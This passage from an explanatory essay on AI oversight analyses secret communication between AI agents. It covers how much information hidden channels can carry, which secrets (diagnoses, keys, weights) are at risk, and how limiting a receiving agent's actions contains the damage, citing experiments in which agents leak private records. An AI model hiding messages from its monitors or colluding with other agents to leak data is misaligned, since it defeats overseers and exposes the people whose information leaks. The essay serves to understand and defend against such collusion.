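Many serious harms do need a lot of information. For example, nobody can run a stolen model from one bit of its weights. Schroeder de Witt concedes that ordinary capacity limits often meet the third condition when the harm is spread over many bits. The strategic argument therefore doesn't change the calculation for model weights, but it does apply to facts such as whether somebody has a particular diagnosis, belongs to a protected group or is likely to default on a loan.

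Even for these facts, one bit is enough only if the receiver already knows which person it describes. A hidden "yes" that could refer to any of 10,000 patients is nearly useless, and identifying the patient would take another 13.3 bits. But an agent's permitted messages usually identify the person already, as when the assistant openly arranges an appointment for a named patient.

An overseer therefore has to consider what the secret is before deciding whether a channel's capacity is low enough. At 0.0304 bits per token, the weights of a large model are fairly safe, but a long-lived key is not, and a yes-or-no fact could leak in a short paragraph.

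### Limiting what the receiver can do

An overseer who cannot keep every damaging bit out of the channel can also limit what the receiver can do with those bits. Schroeder de Witt argues that designers should work out which joint actions are possible when some hidden communication gets through, and limit the worst of them.

In the incident-routing task of Pandey and colleagues, the receiver can only choose one of 16 routes or reject the message. Whatever it learns about the private record, the worst it can do directly is send an incident to the wrong place. If the same receiver could also write to an insurer or set a customer's price, one hidden bit could be enough to cause real harm.

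This defence doesn't depend on detecting the code, and it still works if the agents share a key. That is an advantage if Schroeder de Witt is right that more capable AI will help the agents more than the overseer. On this view, better monitors mainly reduce how many bits get through, while better agents do more with each bit. The prediction is plausible, but nobody can yet quantify either effect.

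Limiting the receiver to a short list of actions does not help if the harmful action is one it needs for its job. In Dineen and colleagues' harder experiment, the receiver had to choose which of four network connections to block, all of them permitted choices, and the leaked secret indicated which one. An overseer could hold such decisions for review before they take effect, but that would slow the response to a real attack, and the reviewer would see a reasonable decision with no sign that it relied on a leak.

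Restricting the receiving agent's actions also fails when the harm comes from somebody knowing the fact. The company that runs the agent may be able to read its memory, whatever the agent is allowed to do. The overseer then also has to control what the agent stores, which it usually cannot do in another company's system. The only dependable ways to keep a diagnosis from reaching an outside agent are to keep the record away from the sender or to restrict the channel so tightly that not even one bit can get through.
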